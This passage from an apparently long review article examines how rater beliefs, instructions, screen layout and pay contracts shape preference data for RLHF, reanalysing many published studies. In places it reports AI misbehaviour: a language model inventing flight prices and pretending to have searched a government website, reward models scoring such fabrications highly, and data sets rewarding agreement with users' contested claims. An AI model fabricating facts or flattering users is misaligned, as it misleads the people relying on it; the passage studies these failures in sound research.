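The theorem's definition of the error $\delta$ is a problem. Several beliefs can produce the ideal preferences, and Dandekar and colleagues measure the error from the nearest one. Suppose the agent has learned to make the right second choice, so raters should prefer the risky route. Any rater who expects success more than half the time will prefer it, but one who expects success 49% of the time will choose the safe route. With a discount factor of 0.9, this rater values the risky route at −0.18, while a rater who expects slightly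 more than 50% values it just above 0. The error is therefore about 0.18, and the theorem allows a loss of about 1.8, but the actual loss is 9, the discounted value of the prize.

The bound does hold for a single error if $\delta$ is the distance from the value that the trained agent actually achieves, as in the proof. The error in this example is then 9.18, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 91.8. With this definition of $\delta$, the theorem supports giving raters accurate expectations of the trained agent, but it doesn't show that it is enough for their beliefs to be close to some ideal belief.

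Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters on a 7-by-7 grid. The goal was worth 200, and two cliff squares, each worth −200, lay directly between it and the start. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time, to represent any lasting limit on its abilities. The raters compared random trajectories while assuming a level of randomness in the agent's actions, which could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

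| Randomness that raters assumed | Agent 0% random | Agent 10% random | Agent 30% random | Agent 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The agent that was 10% random did best when raters assumed it was perfect. Beliefs further from the truth didn't always give worse results. The agent that was 50% random did worst when raters assumed it was 10% random, not 0%.

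Overestimating the agent did less harm in this grid than underestimating it. Raters who assumed a perfect agent lost at most 1.1 points compared with raters who had the correct belief, while raters who underestimated a perfect agent lost 4.4 to 6.2 points. A designer who knows little about how good the agent will become might therefore let raters assume competence, at least in a task like this one. If a mistake could kill someone, the designer would also need to know how often the trained agent makes mistakes, which the average return doesn't show.

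### Changing what people expect of a car

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about an agent change real people's choices. They recruited 259 people on Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well and overtake a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third watched neither video.

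Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but one video showed faster driving that could go wrong if the car repeated it imperfectly. For example, the car overtook a slow driver in one video and stayed behind in the other. The instructions explained that the answers would help improve a self-driving car, so that people would think about how a learning car might behave later.

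People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, so if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would prefer more cautious driving about two times in three. The group that had watched neither video fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either group.

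This test used one average per person, so unlike the tests in the delivery experiments, it didn't count 15 answers from one person as 15 independent observations. The filtering is a bigger concern. Only 146 of the 259 people passed the checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight more to leave 46 in each group. They also used only the answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. A video of crashes could change which comparisons people feel sure about, so that the averages cover different pairs in different groups. Repeating the analysis with every answer would show whether this matters.

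The videos changed what people thought of the car. Participants who watched one wrote comments on the car's abilities, and the language model GPT-4 scored the comments lower after the crashes. But a crash can also remind people how much they care about safety, and if they then give more weight to avoiding injury, their values have changed even if their opinion of the car hasn't. The experiment can't separate this change in values from a change in beliefs, and only a change in beliefs leaves the rater's reward function unchanged. Asking people before and after the video how much time they would give up to avoid a given risk of a crash would help to tell the two apart.

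No one trained a car on these preferences, either. The human study shows that a video can change people's choices, and the simulation shows that raters' beliefs can change the trained agent, but neither shows that a video leads to a better agent.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits, such as a car that can't turn sharply. They also suggest alternating between training and collecting preferences, and showing raters the latest version of the agent before each round. The first suggestion is safer, because a limit that training can't remove will still apply to the trained agent. The second could mislead raters early on, when the agent drives badly but will soon improve. In the grid, an agent that would have become perfect lost more than half its return when raters underestimated it. Showing raters a forecast of the trained agent, based on how similar agents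 improved, would fit the theory better.

### What the grid-world experiments can show

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published their experiments in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Together, the experiments support moving people towards partial return much more strongly than moving them towards regret. The table gives the change in noiseless accuracy, in percentage points, compared with each experiment's control group.

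| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | +26.7 | +19.9 |
| Lesson, same task | +21.8 | +6.6 |
| Lesson, new task | +26.3 | −0.3 |
| Question | +10.4 | −1.2 |
| Question, task with chance | not tested | −4.7 |

Four experiments with separate groups of people found gains for partial return, and three of the gains exceeded 20 points. This agreement is better evidence than any single p-value in the paper. For regret, only displaying the number on the screen had a large effect, and designers don't have that number outside an experiment.

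The p-values are hard to rely on because the tests treat each choice as a separate observation, although the experiments assigned people to groups. The 437 usable answers from the group that judged immediate outcomes came from only nine people. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two groups of nine would differ by at least 10.4 points by chance about 3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that rises to about 14%. The wording result for partial return is therefore promising but uncertain.

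As in the first training experiment, some p-values for accuracy don't match the published percentages. For the question about immediate outcomes, the paper reports 0.0157, but repeating the test with the published percentages and counts gives about 0.002. For the lesson on partial return in the new task, the paper reports 0.049, but with roughly 480 answers per group the value should be around $10^{-20}$. The corrected values don't change which results fall below 0.05.

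The comprehension checks removed 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment: 11 of 20 in the control group, 9 of 18 in the group asked about immediate outcomes, and 13 of 22 in the group asked about decision-making. These proportions are similar enough that the exclusions probably don't explain the gain for partial return.

The evidence on learned rewards is weaker, because the researchers judged the improvements by eye from curves. They counted an improvement in the learned reward in eight of ten comparisons with a control group. In three of those eight, the intervention hadn't significantly improved conformance. In another comparison, conformance rose by 22 points but the learned reward got worse. So these experiments show that people can change how they compare segments, but they don't establish that greater conformance improves the learned reward.

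A larger version of the wording experiment would be cheap. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. With the same exclusion rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 140 per group. Paying participants in two groups $3.75 each would cost about $1,050.

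## Experiments on instructions, wording and pay for raters of language-model responses

When raters compare two single responses to a prompt, partial return and regret predict the same choices, so raters don't need to be taught to use one instead of the other. The learner still assumes that each response has one quality score, $r(x,y)$, that all raters read "better" as meaning a higher score, and that their errors follow the logistic rule. Instructions can change how raters read the question. Screen layout can bias all raters' answers in the same direction, and the learner will attribute that bias to the responses. Pay mainly affects how carefully raters work, and so how many errors they make.

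Without guidance, raters don't share a standard. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in labelled data, points out that they may weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently. If $s$ stands for a rater's reading of "better", the learner sees an average over readings:

$$\bar P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1 \mid s) - r(x,y_2 \mid s))}}\right].$$

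Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula with $s$ as the rater's condition, such as strain from distressing work. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiment, but the same mathematics applies when $s$ is the rater's reading of a question.

Suppose response A is correct but curt, and response B is friendly but contains a mistake. Half the raters take "better" to mean more accurate and favor A by 4, while the other half take it to mean more pleasant and favor B by 1. Raters then choose A 63% of the time, and the learner infers that A leads by 0.5, which matches neither group's view nor their average of 1.5. If instructions put accuracy first and everybody follows them, raters choose A 98% of the time and the learner infers a lead of 4. The choices then follow a consistent standard, but they no longer reflect the other raters'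 liking for a pleasant tone.

Researchers can check whether new instructions make raters agree more, whether a model trained on the answers predicts answers it hasn't seen, and whether people who never read the instructions prefer the resulting system. A guideline to choose the longer response would do very well on agreement and prediction, but the resulting chatbot would write needlessly long responses.

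### Guidelines or personal judgment

The best-known comparison of instructions predates most commercial RLHF and concerns hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, under which raters use their own judgment, from prescriptive ones, under which they all apply one written standard. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

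| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning complete agreement. The published figures imply that random answers in the first group's overall proportions would agree about 67% of the time, so 74% is only about 7 percentage points above chance.

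The detailed guidelines produced the agreement, and asking about "the criteria" made no difference by itself. People who had only a short definition disagreed about as much as people asked for their feelings, and the posts they disagreed about weren't systematically different. Many instructions for comparing responses probably resemble the short-definition condition, giving a word such as "helpful" and a sentence or two of explanation. Röttger and colleagues argue that such data neither survey people's beliefs nor encode a single belief consistently.

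They measured only agreement and trained no model, so the experiment can't show whether the guidelines were good. Agreement also means something different under each kind of instruction. When raters apply a written standard, a disagreement means that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear. A disagreement between raters giving their own opinions may be what the researcher wanted to find out, although disagreement caused by carelessness looks the same in the data.

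*RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced raters judge 100 pairs of responses under two sets of criteria. They chose the reference answer 92.0% of the time with criteria written by people and 61.0% of the time with criteria written by Google's model Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. Even with only 100 pairs, a 31-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of pairs, so bad criteria can evidently mislead competent raters. But the human-written criteria and the reference answers come from the same benchmark, which would help them match, and the test had no condition without criteria. It also had too few raters to show how much the effect varies between people.

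Some recent data sets are openly descriptive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment data set, for which researchers told 3,603 people in five countries to rely only on their own opinions and preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares Community Alignment with HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic, and with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Where the user's factual claim was contested, the margin in favour of responses that agreed with the user was 9.8% in HH-RLHF, 7.8% in Chatbot Arena and 1.1% in Community Alignment.

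These data sets differ in their raters, prompts and responses as well as their instructions, so the instructions may not explain the result. If anything, asking raters for their personal opinion might increase the reward for agreement. Only an experiment that gives similar people different instructions for the same pairs could separate these causes.

### Judging the parts or the whole

Guidelines often split a judgment into smaller questions. A designer might ask raters whether a response contains insults, false claims or dangerous advice, and then use a formula to decide whether it is acceptable. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people for the overall judgment directly.

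The researchers invented a dress code, a school-meal policy, a rule on dogs in flats and a policy for online comments, each of which prohibited three features. They collected 2,000 images or texts for each rule. One group of labellers marked which of the three features were present in each item, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a labeller marked any of them. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people labelled every item in each condition.

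People found fewer violations when they judged for themselves whether the rule was broken, although the labels should have matched because the rule depended only on the features. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The two questions produced significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals.

The formula could cause some of this. If a labeller wrongly says yes to each of three features 5% of the time, the formula gives a false violation 14% of the time. But people who gave verdicts also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling the first group what the labels were for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference. Asking about compliance instead of violation had no significant effect on verdicts, and neither did changing whether the verdict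 or the features came first. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer accuses somebody of breaking a rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted unseen verdicts. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels. The test favours models trained on verdicts, because they were trained on the same task. The researchers defend the test by arguing that a system meant to replace a human verdict should reproduce it. Factual labels would be the right ones for a system that only has to detect obscenities.

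Lawyers who judged language-model responses had a related problem when scoring them on separate criteria. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues varied the prompt so that Claude Opus 4.6 would write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys from the same pool scored responses against expert-written rubrics and compared them in pairs. The comparisons matched the intended quality order better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is the right order and 0 is no relation. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

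The gap was smaller for individual judgments. Comparisons favoured the intended response 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Averaging accounts for much of the difference between this gap and the larger one. If the 1,530 comparisons were spread evenly, each pair of quality levels in a task would get 17. The majority of 17 independent comparisons, each right 66.9% of the time, is right about 93% of the time. Averaging improves accuracy much less when each judgment is right only 54.2% of the time.

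The result depends on how the quality levels were made. The prompts may have changed things that lawyers notice but the rubrics don't measure. That is a fair criticism of those rubrics, but not of every rubric. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to the rubrics they used, and cite work on following instructions in which models trained with rubrics did better than those trained with preference-based rewards. The practical lesson for designers is to collect some overall judgments alongside the rubric scores and investigate when they disagree.

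### The layout of the task

Raters who read identical definitions can still give different answers because of how the questions are laid out on the screen. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets as offensive, hateful, both or neither. Every tweet got three labels in each layout. The researchers then trained a separate BERT model, a small language model by current standards, on each layout's labels and tested every model on a mixture of held-out labels from all five layouts. The accuracy below is balanced, meaning that it is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it.

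| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model's accuracy on offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% |

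The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind, perhaps because people could finish a tweet with one click, even when both labels applied. In the two layouts with separate rounds, people applied each label less often when they looked for it in the second round. This is consistent with fatigue, which Kern and colleagues also suspect. Unlike the tests in the delivery experiments, their tests of these labels account for each person having labelled many tweets.

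Layout had a modest effect on the models, at most 3 points for offensive language. The single-screen model's poor result is also hard to interpret, because four fifths of the test labels came from other layouts. The single-screen layout did, however, give the best test results for hateful language. The experiment shows that layout changes what a model learns, but it doesn't establish which layout gives the most accurate labels.

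When raters must choose between two responses, the closest equivalent to saying yes less often is a preference for a position on the screen, which adds a constant $b$ to the gap in favour of the response shown first. Suppose the better response leads by 1 and $b$ is 0.5. Raters choose it 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. If it always comes first, the learner overestimates the lead as 1.5. Randomising the order gives an average of 72%, which implies a lead of 0.94, so it removes nearly all of this distortion. Randomising the responses can't correct the effect of asking about harm just before overall preference, because every rater sees the questions in that order.

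### From agreement to a better system

Agreement among raters is easy to report and easy to inflate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected at least three people's answers about each pair of responses and, when there were more, kept the three that agreed most. If five people simply choose between two responses, at least three always agree, even if they all choose at random. HelpSteer3's raters also said how strongly they preferred a response, so full agreement wasn't guaranteed, but keeping the three closest answers still makes the raters look more consistent than they were.

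Agreement among raters also doesn't set a firm limit on a model's accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 71.4% of paired judgments and treats this as a practical ceiling for its model, which reached 65.68%. It would be a ceiling if experts were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on all the others. But if the majority were the same size on every pair, a model that always chose the majority's preferred report would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time, so the paper's model may have more room to improve than the 71.4% figure implies.

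Accuracy on held-out preferences can be a poor guide to how well the trained system performs. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference data, used two automatic raters to choose training examples for a language model. One scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a test of how well a model predicts preferences, and the other scored 84.0. The lower-scoring rater produced a system that did better by 1.4 points on average across benchmarks. Simple instructions to score one response at a time also worked better than pairwise comparisons or complex guidelines. Since the raters in *AIR* were AI models, its advice on instructions may not apply to people, who get tired, skip long guidelines and bring their own views.

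Röttger, Balagopalan, Kern and their respective colleagues did not ask people outside their experiments to judge a trained system. Any models in their studies classified images or texts. In the shopping study of hindsight feedback, 200 people tried the finished chatbots, but a language model had supplied the training comparisons.

The missing experiment would randomly assign human raters to different guidelines for judging the same pairs of responses, train systems on the answers given under each guideline, and ask other people which system they prefer. Researchers would need to train several systems per guideline, since two systems can differ by chance. They would also need about 780 independent comparisons to detect a 55% preference for one system with 80% power. Most of the cost would therefore come from the raters and training rather than the final judgments.

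### Paying for careful work

Clear guidelines don't help if raters don't read the responses. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract that pays a bonus for good answers to questions whose answers the company already knows. In one version of their model, effort $\theta$ multiplies the gap in the logistic rule:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

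The rater follows the ordinary rule at $\theta = 1$ and guesses at $\theta = 0$. With a gap of 2, they choose the better response 88% of the time at full effort ($\theta = 1$) and 73% at half effort ($\theta = 0.5$). Economists and machine-learning researchers would call $\theta$ an inverse temperature.

If raters put the same effort into every question, low effort only shrinks the learned rewards without changing their order. The company does lose precision, and for close pairs it needs about four times as many comparisons when effort is halved. Uneven effort does more damage. Suppose the reward for a correct program is 2 higher than for a faulty one, and the reward for a polite reply is 1 higher than for a rude one. If raters check code at half effort but judge manners at full effort, the learned difference is 1 in both cases, which undervalues working code relative to politeness.

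Under the contract, the company mixes $n$ known-answer questions into the work, estimates $\theta$ from the answers, and pays a base wage plus a bonus if the estimate passes a threshold. The rater weighs the expected benefit of the pay against the effort required. The company wants good data for as little pay as possible. Ideally it would observe effort directly and require the level $\theta^*$ that suits it best.

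The main theorem states that some pass-or-fail contract makes the rater choose exactly $\theta^*$, with a variance in the test result of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{pass}) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}\right).$$

No contract of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. The company's shortfall from the ideal case also shrinks at this rate. The variance matters because raters in the model dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for the chance that careful work will still fail.

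This is a slow rate. If a rater's effort never changed, their chance of failing would fall exponentially with the number of questions. A careful rater who failed a 100-question test 1% of the time would fail a 400-question test roughly once in 100 million times. But a rater who responds to the contract notices that a longer test is safer and puts in less effort. Their effort settles roughly $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$ above the threshold, where the bonus no longer justifies extra work. Going from 100 to 400 questions then cuts the failure rate only by a factor of about 2.3.

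Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a slightly different model, in which a rater answers each question either carefully or by tossing a coin. They find the same slow rate for a single bonus. If pay instead rises in proportion to average measured quality, the shortfall shrinks like $1/(\mathcal{I}n)$, where $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much one check reveals about effort, and no other contract has a faster rate. In the golden-questions paper, Liu, Cai and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in the single bonus, because it gives the company firmer control over effort.

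These theorems assume that raters know exactly how pay depends on effort and respond to it optimally. They also assume that raters work equally hard on test questions and other questions. Test questions therefore have to look like ordinary ones, and their answers have to be certain.

Liu, Cai and colleagues find such questions by selecting the pairs about which a reward model, already trained on preferences, is most confident. On most of six data sets, the model matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs about which it was most confident.

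They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, who each compared nine pairs of responses and had to choose the safer response in each pair. Their answers on two of the pairs determined a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these two pairs looked ordinary and had near-certain answers, while for the other 45, the same pairs contained an instruction to select a particular response.

| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | People who failed |
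|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

People who passed the ordinary-looking questions were 11 points more accurate than those who failed, compared with 7 points for the explicit instructions. But each person's accuracy was calculated from seven answers. Chance variation in those answers alone would give the 4-point difference a standard error of more than 5 points, even with the most favourable split, in which half of each group passed. Someone who guessed on both test questions would also pass a quarter of the time.

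However large the difference, it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered the same bonus. At most, it shows that people who get hidden test questions right also do better elsewhere. A comparison group with the same total pay but no condition attached would test the effect of the incentive. The researchers measured neither agreement between raters nor the quality of a system trained on their answers.

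### Known answers where values differ

A company can check raters' known-answer questions against the truth when the question is factual, such as which of two responses contains an arithmetic error, and against its own decision when the question is one of company policy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the policy case "extension", in which raters stand in for the designers, so it makes sense to screen them by their agreement with the designers. A question about what people prefer has neither kind of known answer, and a reward model's confidence mainly reflects what earlier raters tended to choose.

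Checking raters against an expert does little to identify careless ones when people's preferences differ. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other. A careful rater would agree with a careful expert drawn from the same population 52% of the time, and a rater who tosses a coin would agree 50% of the time. The company would need about 5,400 such checks to tell them apart reliably (accepting a 5% chance of accusing the careful rater and a 10% chance of missing the careless one). This is why Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking raters for self-consistency. If the company repeats a question, a careful rater with a stable preference gives the same answer both times, while a rater who tosses a coin does so only half the time. The method still misses careless raters who follow a fixed habit, such as choosing the longer response.

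A bonus creates a further problem when the test questions involve values. Raters can't tell which questions count towards the bonus, because the contract depends on keeping the test questions hidden. Someone with unusual views who wants the money therefore has an incentive to answer every question as they think the company or most other people would. This affects more of the data as the company gets better at disguising its test questions.

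Dismissing raters who fail a test can also distort the learner's ranking. Suppose 10% of raters hold a minority view and fail the test because of it. On another question, all of them prefer response B, while 52% of the remaining raters prefer response A. With everyone included, only 47% prefer A, so removing the minority reverses the ranking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Because they removed people for inconsistency rather than dissent, many of those changes may be improvements, but it isn't possible to tell which from the ratings alone.

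A company that wants to learn what people value can limit bonuses to factual and repeated questions, and tell raters that no other answer affects their pay. But it then can't directly check effort on the questions about values. For comparisons from ordinary chatbot users, *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests inferring how attentive each user was and filtering the data accordingly. This removes the pressure to guess an official answer, but the model that infers attention still has to distinguish inattentive users from those who disagree with the others.

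## Published records of how language-model raters are instructed and trained

Developers have collected far more comparisons of language-model responses than any controlled experiment has, and some have published how they chose and instructed their raters. Almost none of these developers gave a second group of raters different instructions, so their accounts can't isolate the effect of a guideline. The accounts report how often raters agreed, and one is detailed enough to trace a rule from the written instructions to the learned reward.

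### OpenAI's growing supervision of raters

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers sent the data company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had answered themselves. Many pairs were so similar that neither response was clearly better, so agreement was low and quality control was difficult. The researchers also warned against letting the same raters judge the finished system, because a good score would show that training had fitted the system to their judgments, but not that those judgments "capture what we really care about".

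In OpenAI's next project, on summarizing text, the researchers kept much closer contact with raters. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they introduced raters to the task with detailed instructions, kept a channel open for questions and gave them feedback on their work.

The InstructGPT project, which trained a language model to follow users' instructions, added a screening test for raters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the researchers first labelled a small amount of data themselves and then checked how often each candidate agreed with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that those who passed went through onboarding, got detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

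A test like this can raise agreement without making anybody more careful. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' priorities and agree with them on 80% of pairs, while the other half have different priorities and agree on 60%. The researchers compare 20 of each candidate's answers with their own and hire those who match on at least 15. About 80% of the first group pass, compared with 13% of the second. Average agreement with the researchers rises from 70% among the candidates to 77% among the people hired, and the share with different priorities falls from 50% to about 14%.

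The InstructGPT researchers also had to tell raters what to do when criteria conflicted, for example when a user asked for something harmful. During training data collection, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers cared about. If raters followed both instructions, they could prefer a response that complied with a harmful request over a refusal in the training data, but prefer the refusal in the evaluation. The learned reward would then favour the response that evaluators rated lower. The final evaluation can reveal this mismatch, but following the training instructions more closely would make it worse.

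### Anthropic's lighter approach

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They wanted to test a training method rather than define those words, and they hoped that varied data from many conversations would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked set.

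The researchers didn't select raters by their answers either. They read samples of conversations from the roughly 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had produced about 80% of the early data. They kept working with those who wrote well and raised interesting topics, guessing that these people would also be better judges of responses. They later hired others through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and discussed difficult cases with the selected raters over Slack.

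Anthropic's raters first saw brief instructions in a pop-up window. For the helpfulness task, the window linked to a longer page with worked examples, and the paper prints excerpts from that page.

Raters talked to a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on data from one task did much worse than chance on data from the other. This is the clearest sign in any of these accounts that the question developers ask raters shapes the learned reward, although the raters' requests to the model also differed between the tasks.

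Raters were asked to choose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from their choice, so it tended to get worse. This was useful for exploring bad behaviour, but it gave the learner few examples of a really good reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise other developers to have raters choose the better response.

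### What an agreement rate measures

The published agreement rates compare different people and different material.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | A rater and a researcher | 73% |
| OpenAI summaries | Two raters | 72% |
| OpenAI summaries | Two researchers | 65% on the hardest pairs, 80% on the easiest |
| OpenAI summaries | Two researchers who had discussed the pair | about 95% |
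| InstructGPT | Two raters who had passed the screening test | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two raters hired without the test | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | A rater and a researcher | about 63% |

The figures for summaries come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The survey of RLHF gives a higher figure, 77%, for raters and researchers in the same project, so the rate can vary within a project depending on which comparisons are included.

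It is tempting to credit closer supervision for OpenAI's higher rates, and Bai and colleagues themselves call their 63% poor compared with OpenAI's results. But agreement also depends on how similar the two responses are. Suppose two raters have the same reward function and follow the logistic rule exactly. If each chooses the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

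With a gap of 1 between the responses, $p$ is 0.73 and raters agree 61% of the time; with a gap of 2, they agree 79%. Agreement of 63% corresponds to a gap of about 1.1, and 72.6% to a gap of about 1.6. Anthropic's raters could therefore have been as good as OpenAI's but judged closer pairs.

There is some evidence that they did. Bai and colleagues calculated the 63% from about 320 comparisons, and their reward models were several percentage points less accurate on those than on the whole test set. They also tried having raters review each other's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor measure of quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between the responses became harder, so people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A developer who paid or dismissed raters based on agreement would have penalised some of the most useful conversations.

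The InstructGPT figures don't show that screening raised agreement either, since the unscreened raters agreed more often. If the published margins of error (1.5 and 1.3 points) are standard errors, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. But the two groups may have compared different responses, so the difference isn't good evidence that screening lowered agreement.

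Results from the summary project can be used to estimate how much disagreement came from random slips. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority answer of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If every rater and researcher had the same chance of choosing the better summary on every pair, 72% agreement would mean that each was right 83% of the time. A majority of three raters would then agree with a researcher 78% of the time, which is close to the reported 77%. If people had instead been unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided about the rest, taking a majority wouldn't have increased agreement.

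Much of the disagreement was therefore probably noise, which the learner can average out without a new guideline. This fits two other findings from the project. Leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't help, and according to the survey of RLHF, leaving out comparisons that raters answered with low confidence generally didn't improve the reward model.

After discussion, the researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time. They may have pointed out details that a colleague had missed, or the more confident person may have persuaded the other. To find out which, each person could record an answer before the discussion and judge similar pairs alone afterwards.

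### One rule, from text to reward

Anthropic's longer instructions state a clear rule about honesty, which is never to reward the model for saying something false. One of the examples is a request for the cost of flights from Dallas to Atlanta. The model had no access to current prices. A rater who believed every response would probably rank them differently from the guideline:

| Response | Rank for a rater who believes it | Rank under the guideline |
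|---|---|---|
| Gives an exact price, which the model has invented | 1 | 3 |
| Admits it can't look up prices, suggests a search engine and gives a rough estimate | 2 | 1 |
| Says that it can't search the internet, so it can't help | 3 | 2 |

The rule puts honesty ahead of completeness, so the answer with the invented price drops from first place to last, below even an unhelpful admission. But raters can apply the rule only when they notice that something is false.

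Suppose raters who notice that the price is invented favour the bare admission by 2, and raters who don't notice favour the invented price by 2. If 30% notice, 65% of all choices go to the invented price, and the learner infers that it is better by about 0.6. More than half of the raters must notice before the learner ranks the two responses in the order the guideline requires. Everyone in this example accepts the rule, so making it stricter or repeating it in bold would change nothing, but giving raters a search tool and time to use it might help.

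Anthropic's written instructions warned raters that the model often made up websites and told them to be very suspicious of links. Bai and colleagues report that raters nevertheless often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, which are among the easiest falsehoods to check. Anthropic also asked raters to check specific claims, although the researchers write that they didn't expect much fact-checking.

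The reward model made similar mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested it on comparisons written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it scored the intended response higher 86% of the time. In three notable high-confidence errors, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

In the worst case, the question was how American presidential elections work. One response was an admission of ignorance and a suggestion to use Google. The other claimed to come from a search of a government website. It put the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250 or more. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. The guideline forbids both the false facts and the pretended search, but the reward model gave the second response a much higher score.

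This example doesn't prove that the raters' labels caused the error. Researchers wrote the misleading answer, but the reward model was trained only on responses from language models, so the answer may have been too unlike its training data for it to score accurately. Bai and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by checking how raters judged misleading answers written by models.

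Bai and colleagues' larger models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers presume that some of the improvement in honesty came from instructing raters to reward only honest responses, but they couldn't test this because all their raters had that instruction.

The guideline also told raters to choose a button near the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. The researchers then removed every comparison with the weakest level of preference. If raters followed the instruction, many pairs of bad responses never reached the learner. As the guideline intended, this kept the learner from learning that one invented website was better than another, but it also removed evidence about which of two bad responses does less harm.

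### Separate answers for separate rules

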